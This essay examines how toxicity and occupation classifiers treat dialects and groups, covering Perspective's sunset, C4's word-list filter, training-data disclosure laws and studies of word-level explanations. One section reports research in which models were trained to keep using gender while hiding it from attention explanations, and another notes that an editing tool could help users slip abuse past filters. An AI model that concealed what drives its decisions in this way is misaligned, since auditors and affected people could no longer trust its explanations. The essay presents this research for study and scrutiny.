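Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes this to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February and is not directly helping users move to other services. In 2021, it reported 500 million requests a day.

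Researchers were still using Perspective months before its closure. In May 2026, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used it to score X posts about the 2024 American presidential election. From January, nobody will be able to repeat such a study by sending the posts to Perspective, and a commenter who suspects that a site hid a post because of its dialect will have no model to test.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved part of the record by scoring 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets and releasing the scores with an identifier for each text. They left out the texts, partly to respect the terms of the original datasets, so anyone who wants to read one has to find it in its source, and some have probably disappeared. Researchers will be able to use the archive to compare new classifiers with Perspective on those texts. It can't score new sentences, so it can't be used for the kind of test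 that exposed the bias against identity words in 2017.

Outsiders would need the models for that. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the versions for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining score distributions, and to publish the weights where it has the right to. They say this would cost very little, and point out that when Meta gave up Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, it handed the project to the non-profit MLCommons. With the German model, researchers could look for the cause of the repeated scores that Nogara and colleagues could not explain.

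## The C4 web corpus and the laws that require training-data summaries

A site that replaces Perspective with a general language model gets a classifier that learned mostly from unlabelled web pages. Developers choose those pages with automatic filters, and if a filter discards a community's writing, the model has little of that community's language to learn from. Outsiders have examined one such filter closely because the collection it produced, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), can be rebuilt. Google researchers assembled C4 to train a language model called T5. California and the European Union now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not the data itself.

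### The word list

Google's researchers released the scripts that build C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues put a copy of the corpus online for anyone to download and studied the effects of its filters in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

The raw material was the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The scripts deleted lines that lacked closing punctuation or had fewer than three words. They discarded pages with fewer than five sentences, pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English, and pages containing any word on a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list's original purpose was to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes "porn", "sex" and several slurs, one of which Black speakers have reclaimed.

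A list that works for search suggestions can fail on web pages because pages are much longer. If each word on a harmless page has a chance *p* of being on the list, the filter removes a page of *n* words with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of removal and a 4,000-word page has a 33% chance. A community that uses listed words ten times as often, still only once in 1,000 words, would lose 33% of its 400-word pages.

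Dodge and colleagues could isolate the list's effect because they also built a version of the corpus without it:

| Version | Pages | Tokens (words and punctuation marks) |
|---|---|---|
| All pages identified as English | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Every filter except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Every filter (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed 30 million pages, under 8% of the total but 21% of the text, because the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430.

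### Whose pages disappeared

To find out what the removed pages were about, the researchers used a program to sort 100,000 of them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

The researchers then searched for 22 kinds of identity mention and calculated how much more often each one occurred on removed pages than chance would predict. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest link with removal, well ahead of words for race and ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were harmless, so most were the kind of page the filter was meant to catch. "Heterosexual" was also strongly linked with removal, which suggests that the filter's word list penalised writing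 about sexuality in general. The list contains "sex", which may be why some discussions of same-sex marriage were removed.

To identify dialect, they used the same public model that researchers had applied to the hate-speech tweets, and labeled each page with the dialect to which the model assigned the highest probability.

| Dialect assigned to the page | Removed by the word list | Share of the pages left in C4 |
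|---|---|---|
| African American English (AAE) | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Part of the gap may be circular, as it was for the tweets, because a reclaimed slur makes a page more likely both to be classified as AAE and to contain a listed word. The model was also trained on tweets, which differ from most web pages.

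The list explains only a small part of the scarcity of AAE in C4. If 0.07% of the remaining pages are in AAE and the list removed 42% of the original AAE pages, it deleted about 185,000 of them. Restoring these and all the other removed pages would raise the AAE share to about 0.11%. Most of the shortage therefore arose earlier, from what people publish on the web, what Common Crawl collects or what the other filters discard. The English detector may have rejected some dialect text, but the study measured only the list's effect. C4 was also geographically uneven. About half of a sample of its pages were hosted in the United States, and only about three pages were hosted in Nigeria for every 10,000 hosted in the United States, although many websites use servers abroad.

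Dodge and colleagues came closest to showing how a model trained on C4 treats people when they tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering version of T5. They gave it 294,000 questions that required a choice between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. Its answers favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's New York Times articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. The researchers say they have not shown a causal link between the corpus and the model's answers. They also expected models to work badly on text from the groups whose writing the list had removed, but did not test this by training a model on a version of C4 made without the list.

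### Open corpora and traced outputs

Dodge and colleagues advised against using word lists to filter web text and asked developers to document what they exclude as well as what they include. The Allen Institute for AI, where several of them worked, later released Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion tokens, and the code that built it. Dolma's builders used small classifiers instead of C4's word list to find hateful and sexual sentences in the web pages they collected.

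They trained those classifiers on Jigsaw's labelled Wikipedia comments, where "gay" had appeared far more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. A filter that learned the same association could remove harmless writing about gay people, as the word list did. Anyone can test this because the comments, code and corpus are public. Dolma also includes a copy of C4, and that part of it lacks the pages the word list removed.

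In 2025 the institute added OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the training data of its OLMo models for passages matching a model's answer word for word. A user who gets a strange claim from the model can check whether the same claim appears on a web page in that data, but a match does not prove that the page caused the answer. The tool is of little help to someone whose comment a model has labelled "toxic", because that word occurs in a vast number of training documents, which may have nothing to do with the comment. The tool also cannot find pages that a filter removed from the training data.

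No one knows whether the C4 study led any model to treat AAE speakers or gay people better. Dropping the list may have helped, but the language models that Törnberg tested in 2026 still labelled angry messages toxic more often in AAE than in standard English. The developers of most of those models keep their training data secret, so researchers can't compare how a model treats AAE with how much AAE it was trained on.

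### What California and the European Union require

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, if their developers have released or substantially changed them since the start of 2022. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks.

| | California's AB 2013 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
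| What the developer publishes | A "high-level summary" of its datasets | A summary that follows the European Commission's template |
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | Since 2 August 2025 for new models; older models have until August 2027 |
| Who enforces it | Probably the state's attorney general | The Commission, since August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

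Both rules apply to the language models that sites use in place of traditional toxicity classifiers. They would not cover such a classifier, for example Perspective, because it generates nothing and does only one task.

A California training-data summary must address twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from a court order. They include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, the types of data they contain and how they serve the system's purpose. The developer must also say whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when it was collected, and whether synthetic data was used. The ninth topic covers any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the data and the purpose of that work.

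The law doesn't say how detailed a summary must be, and it has no enforcement provision. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor compliance. Private parties can sue only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money, which a commenter whose post was hidden by a model would struggle to show.

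The Commission's template is more specific. Developers use it to name the main public datasets, describe licensed, user and synthetic data in general terms, and list the websites that supplied the most scraped text, normally the top 10% of domains by volume. They also describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, consider European enforcement the stronger of the two because one body is responsible for it and the fines are substantial, though individuals have no explicit right to sue under the AI Act.

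### A lawful summary of C4

T5 is too old for California's law, but suppose a developer released a new model trained on C4 today. Its summary could truthfully contain the following:

| Topic in AB 2013 | A truthful answer for C4 |
|---|---|
| Source | Public web pages collected by Common Crawl |
| Size | Hundreds of millions of pages |
| Type of data | English text |
| Copyrighted or personal material | Probably includes both |
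| Cleaning and its purpose | Removal of placeholder text, non-English pages and pages with offensive words, to obtain clean English |
| Collection period | April 2019 |

The entry on cleaning would show that a word filter existed, and a suspicious researcher might ask the developer for the list. But most readers would probably find the entry reassuring, because it gives the filter's intended purpose and the law doesn't require it to describe the effects. The summary need not include the list, the number of pages removed or the removal rates of 42% for AAE and 6.2% for white-aligned English. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the statute does not require developers to report on bias or measures against it.

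Readers would learn more from the European summary about what remained in C4. For example, it would show that Google's patent site supplied more text than any other site, which surprised Dodge and colleagues. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of them are probably machine translations. But the template covers measures against illegal content, and most pages with the word "sex" are legal. A developer could probably omit the word list or mention it under optional information.

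Dodge and colleagues could measure how much African American English (AAE) the filter removed because the blocklist, the scripts and the original snapshot were all available. A law that forced the developer to hand over its complete training data would not have been enough, because C4 contains none of the pages the blocklist removed. Someone who had only C4 could see that AAE was rare, but not how much of it had been filtered out.

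The list would have been easy to publish in a summary. An affected user could read it without running any code and notice that a single use of a friendly word would get a page discarded. A researcher with the list and the name of the snapshot could rerun the filter on a sample. If the source material is private, outsiders can't do that, so the developer would have to measure and publish the removal rates. It could publish counts of removed pages by topic and estimated dialect without exposing anyone's text.

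### xAI's challenge

xAI (now SpaceXAI), Elon Musk's company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. On 30 December 2025, two days before the first deadline, it published a partial disclosure. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court heard the appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The appeal concerns only whether to block enforcement against xAI while the case proceeds. The law remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

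xAI argues that the state is forcing it to speak, which the First Amendment generally forbids unless the rule serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. It also calls the law too vague and says that publishing its trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation. Even a partial list of sources, in its view, could tell competitors what data to collect. The trade-secret claim gains some strength from the law's reach back to 2022, Sokhansanj explains, because companies developed those earlier models before they knew they would have to disclose anything.

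California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, for which courts apply a more lenient test. They help people compare systems and judge where biases or limitations might come from. xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting the state with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summary to an ingredient label and notes that developers do not have to disclose their datasets or source code.

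Judge Bernal treated the disclosures as commercial speech and applied an intermediate standard, which required the state to show that they directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. A user might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on certain medical data. But he wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", because evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use for important decisions.

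The C4 example supports both sides of that argument. A newspaper could learn from a summary that a model was trained on general web pages from 2019 and might not have been trained on recent slang. The summary would not help the newspaper predict whether the model would treat AAE fairly, which matters far more to the people whose comments it classifies.

California also faces a dilemma over how much detail to require. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted very general summaries. Sokhansanj argues that if those satisfy the law, xAI will find it much harder to show that compliance would expose valuable secrets. But it is also harder for California to show that such general summaries are useful. Requiring word lists and removal rates would help affected users more, but it would also strengthen xAI's objection. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power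 to demand information ends.

The court's reasoning could matter more than the outcome for AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* cites legal experts who said a broad ruling might invalidate other transparency laws too. If judges treated every compelled statement about training data as legally suspect, a legislature could not easily fix AB 2013 by requiring better information.

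### Three gaps between disclosure and protection

Shen and colleagues examine why laws of this kind fall short of their aims. They distinguish several levels of data transparency:

| Level | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, sources, processing, and whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material |
| 1b. Supply-chain information | How the developer obtained the data, from whom, and who labelled it on what terms |
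| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no when someone asks whether a particular document is in the data |
| 2b. Subset access | A sample of the data, or part of it |
| 2c. Full access | All the data used for at least one stage of developing the model |

They use the term "specification gap" for the mismatch between a law's goal and the information it requires. With a level 1 description, a person can learn whether a model's training data includes personal information. To learn whether the data includes their own blog, they need level 2a, which no current law provides. To judge whether the data represents a population, an auditor needs all of the data or a large random sample of it.

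The C4 study complicates this scheme because the pages that mattered most had been filtered out of the training data, so they belong to none of the levels. An auditor with full access would still need a precise account of the filtering, and ideally the unfiltered text.

Laws that require training-data summaries are hard to enforce because someone who has only the finished model can rarely tell whether a summary is accurate. Many people have modelled proposals for AI on food labels, which show what may happen without checks. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI regulators have far fewer specialists. Developers also have a reason to say little under AB 2013, since admitting to the use of copyrighted books may invite a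 lawsuit that costs much more than a fine for an incomplete summary.

Even a complete and accurate disclosure may change nothing, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Most people can't interpret a technical summary, and if every good model learned from similar web pages, they have no better product to switch to. Developers can also comply without improving anything. After American law required allergen labels to disclose sesame, more products listed it, because companies risked less by over-reporting. An AI developer can likewise say that its data "may include" personal information, which is safe for the company but nearly useless to the reader. Shen and colleagues suggest designing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who could explain them to everyone else. This fits how outsiders found the faults in the hate-speech tweets and C4, but those researchers had the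 texts themselves, not a summary.

They also argue that a representative dataset is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model. Their explanation mainly supports the claim that it isn't necessary. A developer whose data contains too little of one group's writing can give those examples more weight during training. If a group supplies a share *s* of the data and each of its examples counts *w* times, its effective share becomes *ws* / (*ws* + 1 − *s*). Counting each AAE page in C4 about 1.6 times would raise the dialect's share to the 0.11% it would have had without the word list.

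But giving examples more weight can't make up for missing ones. C4 excludes every page that used the reclaimed slur, even in a friendly way, so a model trained on C4 alone could not learn the friendly uses at any weight. Kim, Choi and Kim's image-request filter needed only 1% of dialect examples to treat dialects almost like standard English, but it still needed some. The data doesn't have to match the population, but it must contain examples of what the model will later judge.

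The hate-speech tweets contained a disproportionate amount of African American English (AAE), but the classifiers trained on them were still biased because annotators had labelled so many harmless AAE tweets offensive. A summary listing the share of each dialect would have made the dataset look unusually inclusive. For people whose posts a model classifies, error rates for each group's language would be better evidence than any description of the training data, but neither AB 2013 nor the EU's template requires them.

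### What companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led team, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. In the 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, the average was 40, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had revised the criteria and assessed a somewhat different set of companies, so the fall doesn't mean that each company had become more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

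The index counts disclosures, not their consequences. Shen and colleagues, three of whom helped to create it, say it is unclear what effect each data indicator is supposed to have. A company might earn credit for describing its filters even if, like C4's, they removed AAE pages at almost seven times the rate of white-aligned ones.

The summaries that California's AB 2013 now requires may not raise the scores much. In its summary, OpenAI divides its data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says that collection began around 2018. xAI also names broad groups. Because the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok learned from a particular drawing can check at most a type of source and a period.

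## Experiments that show people why a text got its score

Someone whose comment has been removed usually wants to know what was wrong with it. A summary of the training data doesn't contain the answer, but an explanation of that one decision might. Researchers have built tools that show which words in a text raised its score, and have tested them with people who write comments, moderate posts or judge biographies.

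### How word-level explanations work

The simplest method is to delete words one at a time and score what remains. The comment about parking, "This plan will kill the high street", scored 0.83. Suppose the newspaper's classifier gives these scores to the shortened versions:

| Word deleted | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| This | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| plan | 0.86 | +0.03 |
| will | 0.74 | −0.09 |
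| kill | 0.20 | −0.63 |
| the | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| high | 0.84 | +0.01 |
| street | 0.87 | +0.04 |

"Kill" evidently accounts for most of the score. Deleting "plan" or "street" raises it a little, so those words counted in the reader's favour.

This method can mislead when either of two words is enough to keep the score high. Suppose the reader had written "This stupid plan will kill the high street" and the comment scored 0.95. Without "stupid" it scores 0.83, and without "kill" it scores 0.90, so neither word seems to matter much. With both words removed, it scores 0.20. A reader who learned only that "stupid" had the larger effect would delete it, and the comment would still score above the newspaper's threshold of 0.80.

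One solution is to average over the orders in which the words could have been added. Adding "kill" raises the score by 0.63 if "stupid" is absent, but by only 0.05 if it is already there, for an average of 0.34. Adding "stupid" raises it by 0.70 without "kill" and 0.12 with it, for an average of 0.41. The two averages add up to 0.75, the whole difference between the score with neither word (0.20) and the score with both (0.95). A widely used method called SHAP builds on this idea from game theory. Another method, LIME, deletes many random combinations of words and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores.

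*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from Detoxify, the free classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. Someone had complained that "Bastard, a perfectly good word for centuries" was no longer acceptable. LIME gave "Bastard" a weight of 0.829 towards "toxic", and no other word had a weight above 0.03. The writer was discussing the word rather than insulting anyone with it, so a moderator who saw these weights would have good reason to doubt the score.

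Attention weights are quicker to obtain because the model has already calculated them. Many language models contain an attention mechanism, which combines the numbers representing each word in a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1. Researchers often read these weights as a sign of which words the model relied on. But a large weight doesn't prove that the label would change if the word were missing.

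Counterfactual rewording changes a text as little as possible until the classifier labels it differently, which gives the user an example to follow. Good examples are hard to generate, though. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried this on hateful tweets in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*. One program's versions distorted the meaning or made no sense, and ChatGPT's strayed far from the original, so the team wrote the new versions by hand.

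### RECAST

*RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) combines several of these methods in a text editor. A bar at the top shows the comment's toxicity score and moves as the user types. The editor underlines each word, using darker lines for words with larger attention weights. It highlights a word in yellow if its weight is above 0.2 and replacing it with a milder word would lower the comment's score.

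When the user points at a yellow word, the editor lists replacements. It starts with the 10 words closest in meaning and the 20 that a language model ranks as most likely in that position, then drops any that score above 0.4 on their own or don't improve the comment. The scores come from BERT, a 2018 language model that Wright and colleagues trained further on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments.

They chose attention mainly for its speed. It took about a tenth of a second, while a method based on the model's gradients (how much the score reacts to tiny changes in each word's numbers) took nearly two seconds. On 50 comments, both methods largely picked out the words the researchers had marked as toxic. That comparison checks whether the highlights look sensible to people, but it can't detect a model that relies on something people wouldn't expect. The yellow highlights are more trustworthy because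 the editor has rescored the comment with each replacement.

For the first study, Wright and colleagues recruited 50 Americans on a crowdwork site. Each participant edited four toxic comments in an ordinary text editor, watched a video about RECAST and then edited four more with it. Afterwards, 78% agreed that RECAST was easy to use, 70% that it helped reduce toxicity and 80% that it helped them understand how the model identified toxic comments.

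Several participants noticed that the model reacted to single words and to slang. One wrote test sentences, and the model scored a crude but affectionate sentence about a friend as 100% toxic and "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow" as 2%. This participant had clearly understood something important about the model. For most of the others, the only evidence of understanding is what they said, because the study didn't ask them to predict the scores of new comments.

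In the second study, 1,458 other crowdworkers judged the results. They saw an original comment, an edit made with RECAST and an edit made without it, and did not know which was which. Three people rated each set.

| Result | Edited without RECAST | Edited with RECAST |
|---|---|---|
| Model still classified the comment as toxic | 9.9% | 2.4% |
| Raters thought the edit kept the original meaning | 60% | 60% |
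| Toxicity according to the raters | Lower on average | Higher on average |
| Correlation between the raters' scores for the original and the edit | −0.03 | 0.15 |

So people gave worse ratings to the comments that the model rated best. The correlations suggest how this happened. In the ordinary editor, participants sometimes made a mild comment worse, but they often greatly improved the nastiest ones. With RECAST, comments tended to stay about as toxic as they had been. However, the correlation of 0.15 is weak and could be due to chance.

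The experiment used only nine original comments, and participants edited other people's words. They also always used RECAST second, so practice or boredom may have affected the results. Researchers would need a larger study to estimate how often such a tool makes comments nastier. The gap between the model's scores and the raters' judgments is harder to dismiss, because both apply to the same edits.

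### A correct explanation of a poor measure

RECAST's yellow highlights correctly identified words that raised the model's toxicity score, and replacing those words lowered it. If the score had been a good measure of toxicity, participants who followed the highlights would have written comments that were less toxic. The problem is therefore the score's construct validity, and a more precise explanation would only have helped people find those words sooner.

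Suppose someone writes, "Only an idiot would vote for this plan," and a model scores the comment 0.90. The writer changes "an idiot" to "a small child" and the score drops to 0.10, but the comment is still contemptuous. Insulting words and contempt usually occur together in ordinary comments, so a model that mainly detects the words does well in tests. Once people edit their comments to lower the score, they remove the insulting words but may leave the contempt, which makes the score much less useful.

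The design of the editor may have made this worse, because swapping one word and watching the bar fall is easier than rewriting a sentence. But if the score had stayed high until the contempt was gone, people who swapped words until the bar fell would still have removed the contempt.

Wright and colleagues knew that people could use RECAST to get abuse past a filter, and tried to prevent this by withholding suggestions for explicit hate speech. But if a filter keeps removing someone's harmless slang, that person can also use RECAST to show the platform which word raises the score.

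### Explanations for moderators

Affected users may also benefit indirectly if explanations help moderators catch a classifier's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by asking 283 crowdworkers, acting as moderators, to judge 12 tweets that a classifier had labelled as anti-Asian hate, six of them wrongly. One group saw only the tweets, another saw the influential words highlighted, and a third saw a slightly changed version of each tweet that the classifier did not label as hate.

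One of the changed tweets was the original without the hashtag #ChineseVirus. It still insulted Chinese people, but the study presented it to participants as not hateful. Participants who saw such versions agreed slightly more with anti-Asian statements afterwards, by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the group without explanations. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the classifier's wrong label made prejudice seem acceptable. Participants who instead saw highlighted words reported a smaller rise in negative feelings than the group without explanations (1.7 points against 3.4, summed over six ratings). The study measured five outcomes, so one or two modest differences could have arisen by chance.

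Professional moderators know the rules much better than crowdworkers. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 moderators at Snapchat judge 2,400 posts each. For a third of the posts, the moderators also saw the rule the post supposedly broke. For another third, they saw the relevant phrases marked and labelled, for instance as the target of the abuse or a dehumanising comparison.

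Showing moderators the rule made no difference to their speed, and most said they read it only when in doubt. The marked phrases saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, and 84% of moderators preferred them. Accuracy stayed the same, even on harmless posts, so the platform would save time but would not necessarily remove fewer posts by mistake. The savings also depended on good explanations. Calabrese and colleagues prepared theirs largely by hand and kept 80% of them correct, because the best published model for the task reached an F1 of only 0.53.

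### Guessing occupations from biographies

Unlike a comment writer, who can edit and try again, someone whom recruiting software overlooks may never know that it read their biography. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied one task that such software performs, working out a person's occupation from a text about them. They collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations, removed the sentence that named the occupation and trained classifiers to guess it from the rest.

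Their simplest classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test, so their share of the surgeons it recognised was

0.146 × 0.545 / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) ≈ 0.116

Women were already scarce among surgeons, and they would make up 11.6% of those a recruiter found using the classifier. More generally, classifiers tended to miss women in mostly male occupations and men in mostly female ones.

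De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped words such as "she" and "he" to isolate the effect of gendered words. The simplest classifier's prediction then changed for 5.5% of the biographies, and another classifier's for 12.2%. This test can explain individual decisions. For example, some female surgeons' biographies got the label "surgeon" only when the pronouns were male.

Deleting the gendered words narrowed the gaps between men and women but left some of them large. The remaining words still indicated gender, and a program trained to guess it from them was right about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing. To see which words might be acting as substitutes, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at attention weights. When "she" and "he" were missing, their neural network gave more weight to "women", which they took as evidence that it was using the word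 as a proxy for gender.

### Attention weights that hid the use of gender

That evidence is only as good as the attention weights, and a developer can tamper with them. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, took the biographies of surgeons and other physicians and discarded nine-tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that gender became a useful clue. They then trained models to keep using the clue while giving it almost no attention. To do this they added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

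penalty = −*λ* log(1 − *A*)

Here *A* is the share of attention on gendered words, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With no attention on those words the penalty is zero, and it grows without limit as *A* approaches 1. One type of model gave these results:

| Version of the model | Attention on gendered words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without gendered words | None to give | 93.3% |
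| Trained normally | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Trained with the penalty (*λ* = 1) | Less than 0.01% | 96.7% |

The penalised model almost certainly used gender to reach 96.7%. This type of model mixes information between neighbouring words before it calculates attention, so gender information from "Ms." can pass to a harmless word next to it. A simpler type of model, which couldn't do this, compensated for the tiny attention weights on gendered words by making the numbers that represent those words much larger.

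Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions from each version of the model, with the supposedly most influential words highlighted. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the normal model's predictions and none of the penalised model's. They rated the penalised model's false highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, nearly as high as the 3.00 they gave the normal model's. Three people is a very small group, though they agreed almost perfectly.

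Pruthi and colleagues showed that such a deception is possible but did not look for companies practising it. An outsider who could run the model would have a good chance of noticing it by changing "Ms." to "Mr." in many biographies and comparing the results. Publishing the training code would also help, because anyone could read the penalty in it.

### Fairer decisions or only a fairer impression

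Even a truthful explanation helps a job candidate only if the person making the decision uses it well. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this with 600 people. Participants read 14 biographies from the same collection and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They saw a recommendation from an AI system and earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

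The researchers trained two models, one that used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and one that used words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering". They chose 14 biographies on which the two models agreed, so all participants saw the same recommendations. One group saw the first model's words highlighted, another saw the second model's, and a third saw no highlights.

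| Result | No explanation | Job-related words highlighted | Gendered words highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in how often participants mistook professors for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Eight of the 14 recommendations were right, so a participant who accepted all of them would have scored 57%. Neither kind of explanation helped people do noticeably better than that.

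Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that participants who saw gendered words highlighted were more suspicious and overrode the system 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words. They labelled more women as professors and more men as teachers, including people the system had classified correctly. This halved the gap between women and men, although participants were no better at spotting wrong recommendations. Female professors in the test benefited, but the gap narrowed partly because participants mistook more male professors for teachers.

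The gain also depended on how Schoeffer and colleagues had chosen the biographies. All the system's mistakes followed the stereotype of male professors and female teachers, so people who distrusted predictions that fit the stereotype were bound to correct some of them. If the mistakes had gone against the stereotype, the same distrust would have widened the gap.

The job-related highlights did more harm. Participants who saw them thought the system was fairer, although its recommendations were identical, and followed the stereotype more closely in their decisions than people who saw no explanation. An employer with a biased system could therefore improve its reputation, and make its decisions less equal, by switching to an explanation that highlights job-related words.

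Other experiments have had similar results. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes from earlier studies that explanations of this type rarely help people accept an AI system's good advice and reject its bad advice, and some have made people worse at it.

Telling people how biased a system is may work better than telling them which words it used. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 people without legal training decide invented parole cases. Their decisions showed less bias by sex and ethnicity when they saw AI recommendations and a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias than when they decided alone. Much of this improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced between groups. Adding the chart improved fairness only marginally. The chart's bias figures were randomly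 generated, so they couldn't have helped anyone identify bad advice, though seeing them may have made people more careful. The experiment didn't test whether real error rates from an audit would help more.

### When the provider has something to lose

In most of these studies, the researchers wanted the explanation to be useful. A newspaper answering a complaint or an employer facing a discrimination claim has other interests. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations calculated after the decision can't do what the law expects of them when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests.

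Their main reason is that a complicated model's decision has no single true explanation. Different explanation methods measure slightly different things, and each has settings that somebody must choose. Bordt and colleagues applied four respectable methods to the same prediction about the same person and got markedly different accounts of which facts had mattered. On a well-known set of credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual, so a provider can pick the one that suits it without lying.

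They worked with tables of personal data, but the problem is easy to reproduce with text. The newspaper could truthfully tell its reader that the comment about parking would have stayed up without the word "kill", which would come close to admitting the mistake. But if "Sadly, this plan will kill the high street" scores 0.78, just under the threshold, the newspaper could also truthfully say that a more regretful tone would have been enough. The reader would then conclude that the comment had been rude.

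A provider can also influence the explanations through its choice of model. In one of Bordt and colleagues' examples, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. A company could choose the model with the more convenient explanations and justify the choice by citing accuracy.

If the newspaper claimed that removing "kill" lowered the score to 0.20, an outside examiner who could run the classifier could check that claim. Such checks would expose false explanations, but not selective ones. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with that much access no longer needs the newspaper's explanation and would do better to test the classifier directly. Jessamyn West and the participant who wrote test sentences for RECAST both did this, so neither depended on anyone else's choice of explanation.

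Publishing the code and training data would allow stronger tests, including retraining the model with different settings. Bordt and colleagues doubt that even these tests would reveal a correct explanation, because none exists. They also warn that investigating a large system would take a lot of staff and money. Comparing the system's decisions across groups is a more direct way to test for discrimination.

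Bordt and colleagues' argument is weaker when the people giving and receiving an explanation have the same interests. A developer looking for mistakes in its own classifier has no reason to choose flattering explanations, and neither does a company trying to help its moderators. The argument also doesn't rule out simpler models whose workings people can read directly, although Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on how those models hold up when the provider has something to hide.

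### Reasons written by language models

The language models that now do much of text classification can write out a reason along with the label, as OpenAI's policy-reading model routinely does. A sentence such as "The comment threatens violence against shop owners" is much easier to understand than a list of weights. The affected user can compare it with the comment and the site's rules, and object that the comment threatened no shop owner.

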